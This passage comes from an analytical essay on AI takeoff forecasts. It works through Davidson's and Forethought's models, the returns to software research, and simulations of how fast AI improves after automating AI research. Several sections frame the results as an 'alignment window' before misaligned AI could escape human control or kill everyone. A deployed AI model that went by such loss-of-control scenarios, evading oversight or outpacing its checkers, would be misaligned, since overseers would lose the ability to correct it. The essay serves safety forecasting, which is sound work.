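Davidson moved each parameter from its most conservative to its most aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranks them by their effect on the speed of takeoff as follows:

1. How much effective compute full automation requires.
2. The size of the effective FLOP gap.
3. How much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel.
4. How much software improves for a given amount of research.
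5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How badly the tasks AI can't yet do hold up the rest of the research.
7. How far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

The requirement for full automation ranks first partly because it limits how large the gap can be. It also affects how fast AI crosses the gap. If full automation is easy to reach, AI gets to the 20% mark while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips, which leaves developers plenty of room to scale up quickly. But the ranking is for takeoff in general, and the table of percentiles shows that lowering this requirement affects the interval for AI research much less than it affects the interval for the economy.

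If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap means that AI reaches the 20% mark earlier and so starts speeding up research earlier. Full automation then also arrives earlier, but the period between the 20% mark and full automation is longer.

The last item on the list has become more familiar since 2023. A model that thinks for longer, or produces many answers and picks the best, can match a model that took much more computing power to train. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing among 100 solutions improved performance on mathematics problems as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs. That would bring full automation forward, although the final OOM takes the least time.

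Scott Alexander tried the interactive version of the model for his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Most of his changes moved the dates without removing the sharp acceleration near the end. He could remove it by assuming that extra researchers add almost nothing, or that bottlenecks hold up nearly everything. He thought neither setting matched what economists observe, but noted that nobody has observed a workforce of 100 million disembodied researchers. Davidson's "conservative" settings also removed the acceleration, even with those two parameters returned to normal, and Alexander couldn't tell which of the others was responsible. The acceleration is therefore fairly robust to changing one assumption at a time, but less so to changing many together.

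### Objections and Davidson's adjustments

In the model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it can. Davidson expects little delay in AI research because there are no customers to reassure and few regulations to satisfy. But people may take longer to find a use for weak AI than for strong AI. If so, partial automation would start later than in the model, while full automation would arrive at nearly the same time, so the useful part of the window would be shorter than the model's interval.

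The model also leaves out data and the practice environments in which AI learns to do long tasks. Progress would be slower than predicted if these take years to build, or faster if they are easy to produce. In the model, people also move instantly to new work when AI takes over their old work. That is reasonable if AI takes over parts of jobs, but less so if it replaces whole jobs and workers have to retrain.

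A more basic objection is that AI might not improve smoothly. Alexander says researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought somebody might discover an approach so much better than deep learning that calculations about computing power would no longer matter. Their most popular argument is that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees, even though their brains are fairly similar. Davidson finds the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing, but puts the chance of one worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%. A jump like that could take AI across even a wide gap between partial and full automation before anyone had used the intermediate systems for alignment research.

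AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, so it seems strange to expect it to cross the human range in nearly all work within ten years. Davidson replies that those fields attracted much less investment, that some of the progress relied on older methods, and that AI wasn't speeding up its own development. The range among professionals is also narrower than the range from beginner to champion. He still considers this a very important question for further research.

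Alexander is more generally suspicious of forecasts with this many inputs, because a forecaster who gets a strange result can keep adjusting them until it looks sensible. Davidson's model has 16 main parameters and about 50 additional ones, and Alexander notes that its date for full automation agrees well with what people already believed. He is less worried about its estimate of takeoff length, because there was no prevailing opinion for it to match.

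The last column of the percentile table gives Davidson's own beliefs, which correct for several of these problems. He adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because of possible jumps. Otherwise he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations, because of slow adoption and the tedious work of collecting data. For AI research, these corrections stretch the distribution at both ends, with a 10% chance of less than one year and a 10% chance of more than 25 years.

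Davidson thinks AI could probably give clear warning of misalignment only some time after the 20% mark, and could probably kill everyone some time before the 100% mark. If so, the period in which people have seen the problem and can still study it safely is shorter than the interval in his tables, a point he calls "very important".

### Inputs that have gone out of date

The most outdated input is the 2.5-year doubling time for software. Even in 2023, Davidson called this figure conservative and noted that most measurements in particular fields showed doublings every one or two years. Forethought more recently assumed half an order of magnitude of software progress a year, which implies a doubling about every seven months.

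In the four-year example above, software contributes about 0.13 of the 0.4 OOMs that people cross each year. Replacing this with Forethought's 0.5 raises the total to nearly 0.8, which cuts the crossing to about two years. Cutting Davidson's median for research by the same proportion would reduce it from 4.3 years to a little over two. The real correction may be smaller, because some of his 10,000 simulations already assumed faster software progress and because Forethought defines software more broadly. The correction clearly shortens the time, but only a new run of the full model could show by how much.

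The seven-month doubling time doesn't show that full automation is near. In the simulations, software improves that quickly only in the last two years before AI can automate the whole economy. Real software reached that pace while people were still doing most of the research, so the model's starting rate of improvement was too low.

The "wake up" has also come early. Davidson guessed that it would happen around 2034, which Alexander thought far too late in 2023. Early investment brings full automation closer, but it can also make the window longer, because developers who greatly expand their training runs before AI reaches the 20% mark have less room to expand them afterwards. Davidson estimated that in 2022 the largest training run could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 just by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that by 2030 only a factor of 10 to 100 would remain. If no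 room is left, people working without AI cross the gap at 0.4 OOMs a year from the beginning, so 4 OOMs take ten years rather than eight. The four-year example already assumes this lack of room, so early investment doesn't offset the software correction there. It makes the shortest windows less likely, though, since many of those depend on training runs suddenly growing much larger.

Part of the interval may already have passed. Alexander wrote in 2023 that the three-year estimate for the economy would worry him less if he were sure AI couldn't do 20% of jobs yet.

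## Would AI research keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips?

In Forethought's August 2025 paper, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that software progress would keep getting faster after ASARA arrives, even if nobody added another chip. But their central estimate is only just above the threshold between speeding up and slowing down. Several of the steps leading to it are guesses, and a modest change to any of those guesses would put it at or below the threshold.

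### Better researchers, harder problems

Producing new chips requires factories and takes years, but new software can run on existing chips as soon as it is ready. A feedback loop that needs only software could therefore be much faster. Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers, and the papers make it cheaper to run AI researchers.

Suppose a developer's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and that two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easy ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers need three months to write. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which take four researchers four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, with only twice as many researchers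 to write them.

If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this pattern continued indefinitely, software would become infinitely good by the end of the eighth month. In reality, progress would slow down as it approached some physical limit. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

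The *returns to software research*, or r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 0.6 in the example where progress slows and 1.7 in the one where it accelerates. A "doubling" of software means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. An improvement that makes each copy smarter also counts, but somebody has to judge how many extra copies it is worth.

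A fizzle could still be fast. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the current yearly improvement from software and chips together, and the 30-fold improvement would start from AI that can already do all AI research.

### Why the dividing line is r = 1

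Forethought's August model uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of software = constant × (L^α × C^(1 − α))^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, L is research labour, and C is the computing power available for experiments. α is the weight of labour relative to computing power. λ allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers working in parallel get less than twice as much done. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

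Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour, so S can replace L. If C stays fixed, it becomes part of the constant, which leaves

growth rate of software = constant × S^(λα − β)

The extra labour from better software adds λα to the exponent, and the growing difficulty subtracts β. Progress therefore accelerates only if λα is larger than β, which means r = λα/β must be above 1.

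To see how *sharply* it accelerates, let p = λα. This is the number of times the pace of research doubles if the amount of parallel labour doubles. Then β = p/r, and each doubling of software multiplies the pace by

2^(p × (1 − 1/r))

Davidson and Houlden work through a case with r = 2.5 and p = 0.3. The exponent is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18, and 2^0.18 is about 1.13, so progress gets 13% faster with each doubling of software. The pace doubles after 1/0.18, or about 5.6, software doublings, when software is about 50 times better.

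The value of p greatly affects how sharply progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson's examples leave out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting p at 1. With r = 3, each doubling in their example takes 63% as long as the one before, but it would take 87% as long if p were 0.3. Someone who has read only the March 2025 paper may therefore expect a much sharper acceleration than the later model produces from the same r.

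At the central estimate of r = 1.2, progress hardly accelerates. Each doubling of software makes progress only 3.5% faster, so the pace would take 20 doublings to double. It never doubles, because the model also lowers r steadily as software approaches its limits. If those limits are 11 OOMs away, the midpoint of Forethought's range, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after about two OOMs, and the pace by then is at most about a quarter faster than at the start. Nearly all of the speed in that case comes from the initial speed-up when the developer deploys ASARA.

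Eth and Davidson add that real developers would keep buying chips, which they think makes an intelligence explosion more likely. More chips would make progress faster. But when r is below 1, a chip stock that grows at a steady exponential rate can only keep progress from petering out. For progress to accelerate indefinitely, the growth rate of the chip stock would have to keep rising too.

### How Forethought gets to 1.2

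Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate for computer vision by the research organisation Epoch AI. Each time research effort in the field doubled, the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden then adjust this estimate in five ways.

| Step | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | Data, with a wide margin of error |
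| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Judgement between two kinds of indirect evidence |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers can no longer move to larger hardware | 1.7 | Two measured rates, and a judgement about why they differ |
| Some easy improvements are gone by 2030 | 1.2 | A measured rate and a guess about the limits of software |

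The first adjustment is needed because a developer who can train twice as efficiently will usually train a better model rather than the same model for half the price. Small machine learning experiments suggest the improvement in the model is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and choose 2.

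The increase from 2.8 to 4 covers fine-tuning, better prompting and the tools built around a model. These are reasons for an increase, but no calculation is given for its size.

The reduction from 4 to 3 is also a judgement. Past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which deserves some of the credit for their progress. Davidson and Houlden make only a small cut because the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the available computing power. But their own model gives labour and computing power equal weight, so if both had grown equally fast, they should have cut the figure by half.

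More data supports the reduction from 3 to 1.7. Bigger computers let researchers find algorithms that only work at the new scale, which nobody had a reason to look for before. In 2023, Davidson started from OpenAI's 16-month doubling time for image recognition, which is for a fixed level of performance and so removes much of this effect. Epoch's method gave nine months. Davidson and Houlden multiply 3 by 9/16, which assumes that scale explains the entire difference between the two studies, though the studies also differ in other ways.

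For the last step, Eth and Davidson assume that r falls linearly to zero over the 10 OOMs they guess remain before software reaches its limits. Three OOMs of progress by 2030 would then lower r by about 0.5. If ASARA arrives early, after less software progress, it would start with a higher r, so they think an explosion would be more likely.

The result is sensitive to each of these choices. With the 1.7 from the machine learning experiments instead of 2, and everything else unchanged, r is about 1.0. With the 2.5 from the productivity studies, it is 1.5. Without the increase for improvements after training, it is 0.8.

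Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving r a wide log-uniform distribution, from 0.4 to 3.6, so r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. About 58% of that distribution lies above 1. Their "60% chance" of acceleration therefore follows from the range they chose and is not additional evidence.

They also estimate r by counting only improvements that let AI run on less compute, which avoids having to convert gains in intelligence into an equivalent number of copies. They get an r of 1 to 2 and conclude that a value above 1 is still fairly likely. But this estimate leaves out the two reductions for fixed hardware. Applying them would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8, so the case for acceleration depends heavily on AI getting smarter as well as more efficient.

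### How solid is the 1.4?

Epoch's own 90% range for r in computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software vary even more: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider these fields less relevant to frontier AI than computer vision. They also mention a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch that suggested r was at least as high for language models.

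The estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which is as much about how hard r is to measure as about its value. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of the output by that of the input. If research effort grows 10% a year and software efficiency grows 14%, r is 1.4. This works if both have grown steadily for a long time and the researcher has measured the right input.

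Research input is harder to measure than output. For a chess engine, the input could be the number of people working on the leading engines or the number working on game-playing programs worldwide. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster and so gives a lower r. Counting people also leaves out the growing computing power they use, which makes each person look more productive than they would be on fixed hardware. Erdil and colleagues report that the data often can't rule out that measured research effort had no effect on progress. This is a serious weakness because r is supposed to show whether a huge increase in effort would produce more progress.

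Other models provide little independent confirmation, because they use the same source. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its default of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues and allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in the related parameter. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), a set of slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, takes its values of 0.825 for the chess engine Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software from the same paper.

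For comparison, the slides put r at 5 for computer hardware but only 0.32 for productivity in the economy as a whole. Software is therefore a much better candidate for runaway progress than most technologies. In the slides' model, which leaves out experiments, automating 77% of software research would be enough for acceleration if r were 1.3, since 0.77 × 1.3 ≈ 1. If r were 0.825, even full automation wouldn't be enough.

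### How fast does AI software improve today?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine these numbers. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, defined to include computing power as well as people, both triple each year. That gives a return to research of 1, exactly at the threshold.

Their calculation differs from Forethought's in two ways that roughly cancel out. Fixing the supply of chips would halve the return if labour and computing power matter equally, but Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, which doubles the return. So their figure can roughly stand in for r.

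The answer depends heavily on which measurement of progress one uses. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates by Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill and colleagues (2025), Gundlach and colleagues (2025), and Ho (2026). Some cover only *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, and others cover all of development. The last two columns below follow from the yearly rates, assuming research effort triples every year.

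| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time, months | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times | 21 | 0.4 |
| Gundlach, pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 9 | 0.8 |
| Ho 2024, pretraining | 3 times | 8 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, whole process | 3.5 times | 7 | 1.1 |
| Ho 2026, whole process | 10 times | 4 | 2.1 |

The estimates for the whole process are more relevant to what AI companies do, and they favour acceleration. But data on how much computing power models have used since 2024 are poor. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

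Forethought's assumption that software doubles every three months looks much faster than most of this table because it uses different units. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency, shorten it to six months to include improvements after training, then halve that to three to convert training efficiency into equivalent copies.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They calculate that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents arrived, about 60% of what is needed. Forethought considers AI that does all of the research, so the two analyses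 don't conflict. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback loop has been getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They are more worried than Forethought that the acceleration might be narrow or brief. AI may improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making an algorithm run faster, but the rest of the work would then limit overall progress. Some of those tasks also have low ceilings. If the code that controls the chips already gets 50% of their possible performance, better code can at most double it. In either case, r could be above 1 for a while and then fall sharply. Narrow acceleration would be especially unhelpful for conceptual alignment research, which is among the hardest work to check.

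### Did past progress depend on bigger computers?

If past improvements in algorithms helped only because computers kept growing, r could be much lower on a fixed stock of chips than the historical record suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests this by training old and new designs at a range of sizes. One comparison is between the LSTM and its replacement, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the scale of 2017 training runs, it would need about 77 times as much.

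So the same invention helped far more on a big computer. This wasn't true of every improvement, since a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network during training) seemed to help equally at every scale. But the switch to transformers was one of the largest single gains.

Gundlach's rates in the table support the same conclusion. Efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale, so progress at small scale was about 44% as fast on a log scale. Forethought multiplied its estimate of r by 9/16, or 56%, to account for fixed hardware. Using 44% instead would reduce its final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.9.

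However, I would not treat that as a correction. A developer with ASARA would have its chips fixed at the *largest* scale anyone had reached, where many ideas may still be untried. Cunningham and colleagues also find evidence of fast progress at small scale. They report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year, though that level is a fixed and now very modest target.

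### Does retraining get in the way?

The equation treats software improvement as continuous, but much of the improvement takes effect only when a developer trains a new model, which can take months for the most powerful systems. If each generation of AI can design only a slightly better successor, and that successor takes three months to train, then training time limits how fast the loop can run.

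Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose training takes two months and new algorithms make it 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of 3 to cut the training time to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. Developers could also rely more on prompting, tools and short rounds of fine-tuning, none of which require training from scratch. Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they accept that these workarounds might all fail.

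In the August paper, Davidson and Houlden work out how much software progress the first workaround uses up. They assume that training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which takes one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise double after every five software doublings, it now doubles after every six. In their simulations, this adjustment raises the chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year from 56% to 57%, and the chance of at least ten years from 17% to 19%. The chances rise slightly, even though the adjustment slows acceleration, because it also makes progress slow down more gradually after r falls below 1, when developers can go back to longer training runs.

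This is a good answer to the claim that retraining makes acceleration impossible. It is weaker evidence about the length of the delay, because the simulation assumes that developers can keep shortening training smoothly. If a useful training run takes at least a month, for example, each new generation would take at least that long, whatever the value of r.

### What r does to the alignment window

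Suppose that the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month, that p is 0.3, and that r stays constant. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times better, which takes two and a half years at the recent pace that Forethought assumes. The time needed for the first ten doublings and the next ten would be as follows:

| r | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
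| 0.4 | 59 months | Over 100 years |
| 0.7 | 15 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 2.5 | 6 months | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 3.6 | 6 months | 5 to 6 weeks |

If humans lose control within ten doublings of ASARA, r makes only a moderate difference unless it is very low. Raising r from 0.7 to 3.6 shortens the period after full automation from 15 months to 6, while varying the initial speed-up across the range Forethought considers plausible, from 2 to 32 times, changes it 16-fold. If humans can keep control for twenty doublings, r matters much more. The period then lasts more than four years when r is 0.7 and less than seven months when it is 3.6. The later stages would take longer if r fell as software approached its limits, as it does in Forethought's full simulation.

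If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so people have the most time with the most capable AI in the window. If r is above 1, doublings speed up and the most capable AI researchers are available for the shortest time. Better safeguards also add more time when r is lower. Safeguards that keep AI under control for twenty doublings instead of ten would add more than three years to the window if r is 0.7, but less than two months if it is 2.5.

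## How many months after full automation does AI become far superhuman?

In the simulation from Forethought's August 2025 paper, using its median values, AI makes three years' worth of progress in about seven months after a developer deploys ASARA, and six years' worth in about 26 months. Three years' worth would probably put AI somewhat ahead of the best human AI researchers, and six would put it far ahead. Both time estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

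A cautious planner could treat the window as closed after three years of progress past ASARA, because human overseers would by then be checking the work of AI that does the job better than any of them.

### The loop

The core of the simulation is a short loop. Each pass stands for one doubling of software, and consists of four steps:

1. Double the level of software.
2. Add the time this took to the clock.
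3. Calculate how long the next doubling will take.
4. Lower r slightly, because software is now closer to its limits.

The third step uses the formula

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The multiplier is the reciprocal of the earlier multiplier for the pace of progress, so doublings get shorter only while r is above 1. The fourth step subtracts the same amount from r each time, so that r reaches zero when software can't improve any further.

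The user has to supply four numbers. Davidson and Houlden draw each one at random from a range, run the loop, and repeat the process many times.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up: how many times faster software progress becomes when ASARA is deployed | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
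| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median p is the product of two guesses. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to researchers' labour and half to computing power for experiments. They then multiply by 0.6 to allow for duplicated effort, and say they know of no good evidence for that figure. With the other parameters at their medians, varying p across its whole range only changes the estimate from seven months to between six and eight.

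### How much faster is progress at the start?

ASARA increases research labour 900-fold, but no research staff has ever grown that much while its computers stayed the same. Davidson and Houlden therefore collect estimates using several methods.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the total effect | 10 times |
| Asking the same researchers about each source of speed-up separately | 28 times |
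| Asking researchers how much less computing power would slow them down | 21 times |
| A simple economic model of research | 15 times |
| Adding up specific gains, for a superhuman coder | 5 times |
| Adding up specific gains, for a superhuman AI researcher | 417 times |

The first two rows show how much the estimate depends on the question's wording. When asked about the total effect, the five researchers estimated a speed-up of 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole, with a geometric mean of 5. When they considered separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and better use of small experiments, the mean rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden double both means to get the effect on software alone, because they assume software accounts for half of progress.

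The third row and the last two come from the research behind *AI 2027*, which asked AI researchers how they would cope with a tenth of their computing power. They expected to progress about 40% more slowly. If having 90% less computing power per person slows each researcher so little, a vastly larger staff sharing the same chips could still get a lot done.

The economic model treats the two parts of ASARA separately. Having 30 copies of each researcher makes progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. Having each copy think 30 times faster makes progress 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, which is a larger gain because a faster thinker doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Multiplying the two gives a combined speedup of about 15 times.

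Davidson and Houlden choose a median speed-up of 8, lower than every estimate in the table for AI at the level of ASARA, because weaker AI will have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives. The size of this discount is a judgement, and it strongly affects the alignment window because every duration in the simulation is inversely proportional to the speed-up. Using 15 instead of 8 would cut the seven months to four.

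### How much room is left for better software?

Software can't keep improving forever, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much further it can improve in two stages, first up to human-level learning and then from there to the limit.

One estimate assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, so 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. If training ASARA takes 10^28 operations, human learning is 4 orders of magnitude more efficient. Both numbers are very uncertain, so the estimate uses a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

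For the second stage, they list ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than a human brain:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
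| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row is the largest and has the most explicit calculation. Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for language models, is to train on about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable number in the network. The brain has around 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it processes one a second. By this rule, it has about two million times too little data. Extrapolating the language-model results suggests that a network with more balanced training could match the brain with 4.5 OOMs less training computation, though the brain may follow a completely different rule.

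Multiplying all the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the 14 to 10 because it seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs from the first stage gives a total of 6 to 16.

Several of these ranges have almost no evidence behind them. The argument for a better learning algorithm is that evolution searches blindly and sometimes finds poor solutions, such as the giraffe's nerve that runs down its neck and back up. That is a fair reason to expect *some* improvement, but it doesn't help us choose between a factor of 30 and a factor of 3,000. A range of 6 to 16 OOMs is therefore probably too narrow. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that software could improve by about 12 OOMs, possibly more, but it comes from the same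 organisation and so offers little independent support.

Past progress doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency for a model at GPT-2's level improved by 2 OOMs in three years, and it has no examples of much larger gains, which makes 16 OOMs look ambitious. But Epoch measured the fall in the compute needed to train a model of *fixed* ability, whereas the simulation depends on how much better AI can get with a fixed amount of training compute. Davidson and Houlden think there could be much more room for that kind of improvement.

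### The median case, worked by hand

Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubles every three months before ASARA. A speed-up of 8 shortens the doubling time to 0.375 months, or about 11 days.

At one doubling every three months, software goes through four doublings a year. Software accounts for only half of AI progress, so matching a full year of AI progress through software alone takes eight doublings. Three years of progress therefore take 24 doublings, six years take 48, and reaching the limits, 11 years of progress away, takes 88.

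Each year of progress takes eight software doublings. A footnote in the paper converts years of progress into doublings at four a year, but those are doublings of *effective compute*, each of which Davidson and Houlden count as two doublings of software. Their results confirm the figure of eight. Ten years of progress takes 80 software doublings, and 18% of the runs achieve this within a single year. If the limits were only four software doublings away for each year of progress, no run could get further than 16 × 4 = 64.

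Each doubling lowers r by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, so r drops from 1.2 to below 1 after 15 doublings. At its fastest, progress is about a third faster than at the start, with a doubling taking 8.6 days. (The gain looks closer to a quarter if an OOM is counted as only 3.3 doublings, the ordinary conversion for a factor of ten.) Progress then slows, and the 48th doubling takes more than two months.

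| AI progress since ASARA | Months for the latest year of progress | Total months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 years | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 years | 2.9 | 10.3 |
| 5 years | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| 6 years | 11.4 | 26.4 |

The median case is a burst of fast progress followed by a long slowdown. During the burst, each year's worth of progress takes two to three months. Later stages would be much slower, so a developer who could keep AI under control through the first four years' worth of progress might then have more time to study each new system.

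Changing one parameter at a time shows how fragile this picture is:

| Change from the median case | Time for three years of progress | Time for six years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 26 months |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 29 months | Nearly 9 years |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 8 weeks | 7 months |
| r starts at 0.7 | 4.5 years | Effectively never |
| r starts at 2.5 | 3 months | 3.4 months |
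| Limits 6 years of progress away | 9 months | Effectively never |
| Limits 16 years of progress away | 7 months | 15 months |

The limits are highly speculative, but moving them from 6 to 16 OOMs away changes the time AI takes to make the first three years' worth of progress by only about two months. They matter much more for six years' worth, which AI can't reach in any reasonable time if the limits are 6 OOMs away. Uncertainty about the limits therefore makes forecasts of how far an intelligence explosion goes much less reliable, but it has little effect on estimates of how long the alignment window lasts after ASARA if that window closes early.

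Safeguards that hold for six years of progress instead of three would add 19 months in the median case, but only about nine days if r starts at 2.5.

### What the full simulation gives

The paper's main results come from running the loop with random draws for all four parameters. The table also includes the earlier retraining variant and a new variant in which AI gradually speeds up research before ASARA arrives.

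| Result | Main model | With retraining | With a gradual ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within one year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, so the main model's headline chances are about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. They conclude more broadly that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as recently, and might be more than 10 times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast unless someone finds a radically different approach to AI, because ordinary software gains would have to continue for 30 orders of magnitude.

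Most runs are much faster or much slower than the seven-month median. In 41% of runs, the fastest three years of progress take no more than four months. In 43%, they take over a year or never happen. Only 16% fall in between. A plan designed for seven months would therefore be too slow or unnecessarily rushed in most runs.

These percentages describe the fastest year or the fastest four months in each run, whenever that happens. If progress starts slowly and then accelerates, the year in which AI makes three years of progress may begin some time after ASARA is deployed. The chance of making that much progress within a year *of deploying ASARA* is therefore somewhat lower than 57%, and the simulated window is slightly longer than the headline percentages imply.

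The gradual-ramp variant also needs careful interpretation. AI at first adds 10% to the usual pace of software progress, and its contribution grows over five years to a final value between 2 and 32. The chance of ten years of progress in one year nearly doubles. This is surprising because earlier AI has more time to use up the easy improvements.

Davidson and Houlden also changed other parameters in the variant, and they think these changes probably explain its more dramatic results. The main model lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for easy improvements that disappear before ASARA. The variant simulates those improvements directly, so r starts at 1.7. It also puts the limits 3 OOMs further away, because it starts with less advanced software. The variant is therefore poor evidence that a gradual ramp shortens the window, but it does show that the main conclusion about three years of progress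 still holds with a more realistic start.

### How capable is AI after three or six more years of progress?

The step from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT gives some sense of three years of progress, but the simulation starts from ASARA rather than from a model that could barely write a coherent page.

A second comparison uses effective compute, which rises 1,000-fold in three years of progress and a million-fold in six. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase might let a developer run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In their illustration, 30,000 AI researchers as capable as top human experts become 30 million superintelligent ones, and their thinking speed rises from 30 to 120 times that of people.

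Each copy's capability can be described by its rank within a profession. Suppose the median researcher at a leading AI company is about the thousandth best in the world. Moving from the median to the best is then a thousandfold improvement in rank, or 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Greenblatt guesses that a million-fold increase in effective compute would improve rank by 8 OOMs, about 2.7 times the distance from the median researcher to the best one.

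Their illustration starts slightly too high, because ASARA only matches the *average* researcher. Davidson suggests that the best human is about 2 OOMs of rank above that. Six years of progress would then take AI to 6 OOMs above the best human, or twice the gap between the best and the median. *AI 2027* uses the same margin to define a "superintelligent AI researcher".

If rank improves steadily with effective compute, three years of progress is worth 4 OOMs. The first two bring AI level with the best human, and the other two put it ahead by about two thirds of the gap between the best and median humans. This AI would be superhuman at AI research, but a very good human researcher could perhaps still follow much of its work. A planner who worries about losing the ability to check results could sensibly treat this level as the end of the period when AI is both useful and controllable. "Far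 superhuman" better describes the AI that arrives after six years of progress.

This reasoning also assumes that ranks can continue past the best human, though nobody has ever observed a researcher ranked a million times better than the best person alive. And it covers only AI research, so the simulation can't show whether the same AI would be far superhuman at biology, persuasion or war.

### How do other forecasts compare?

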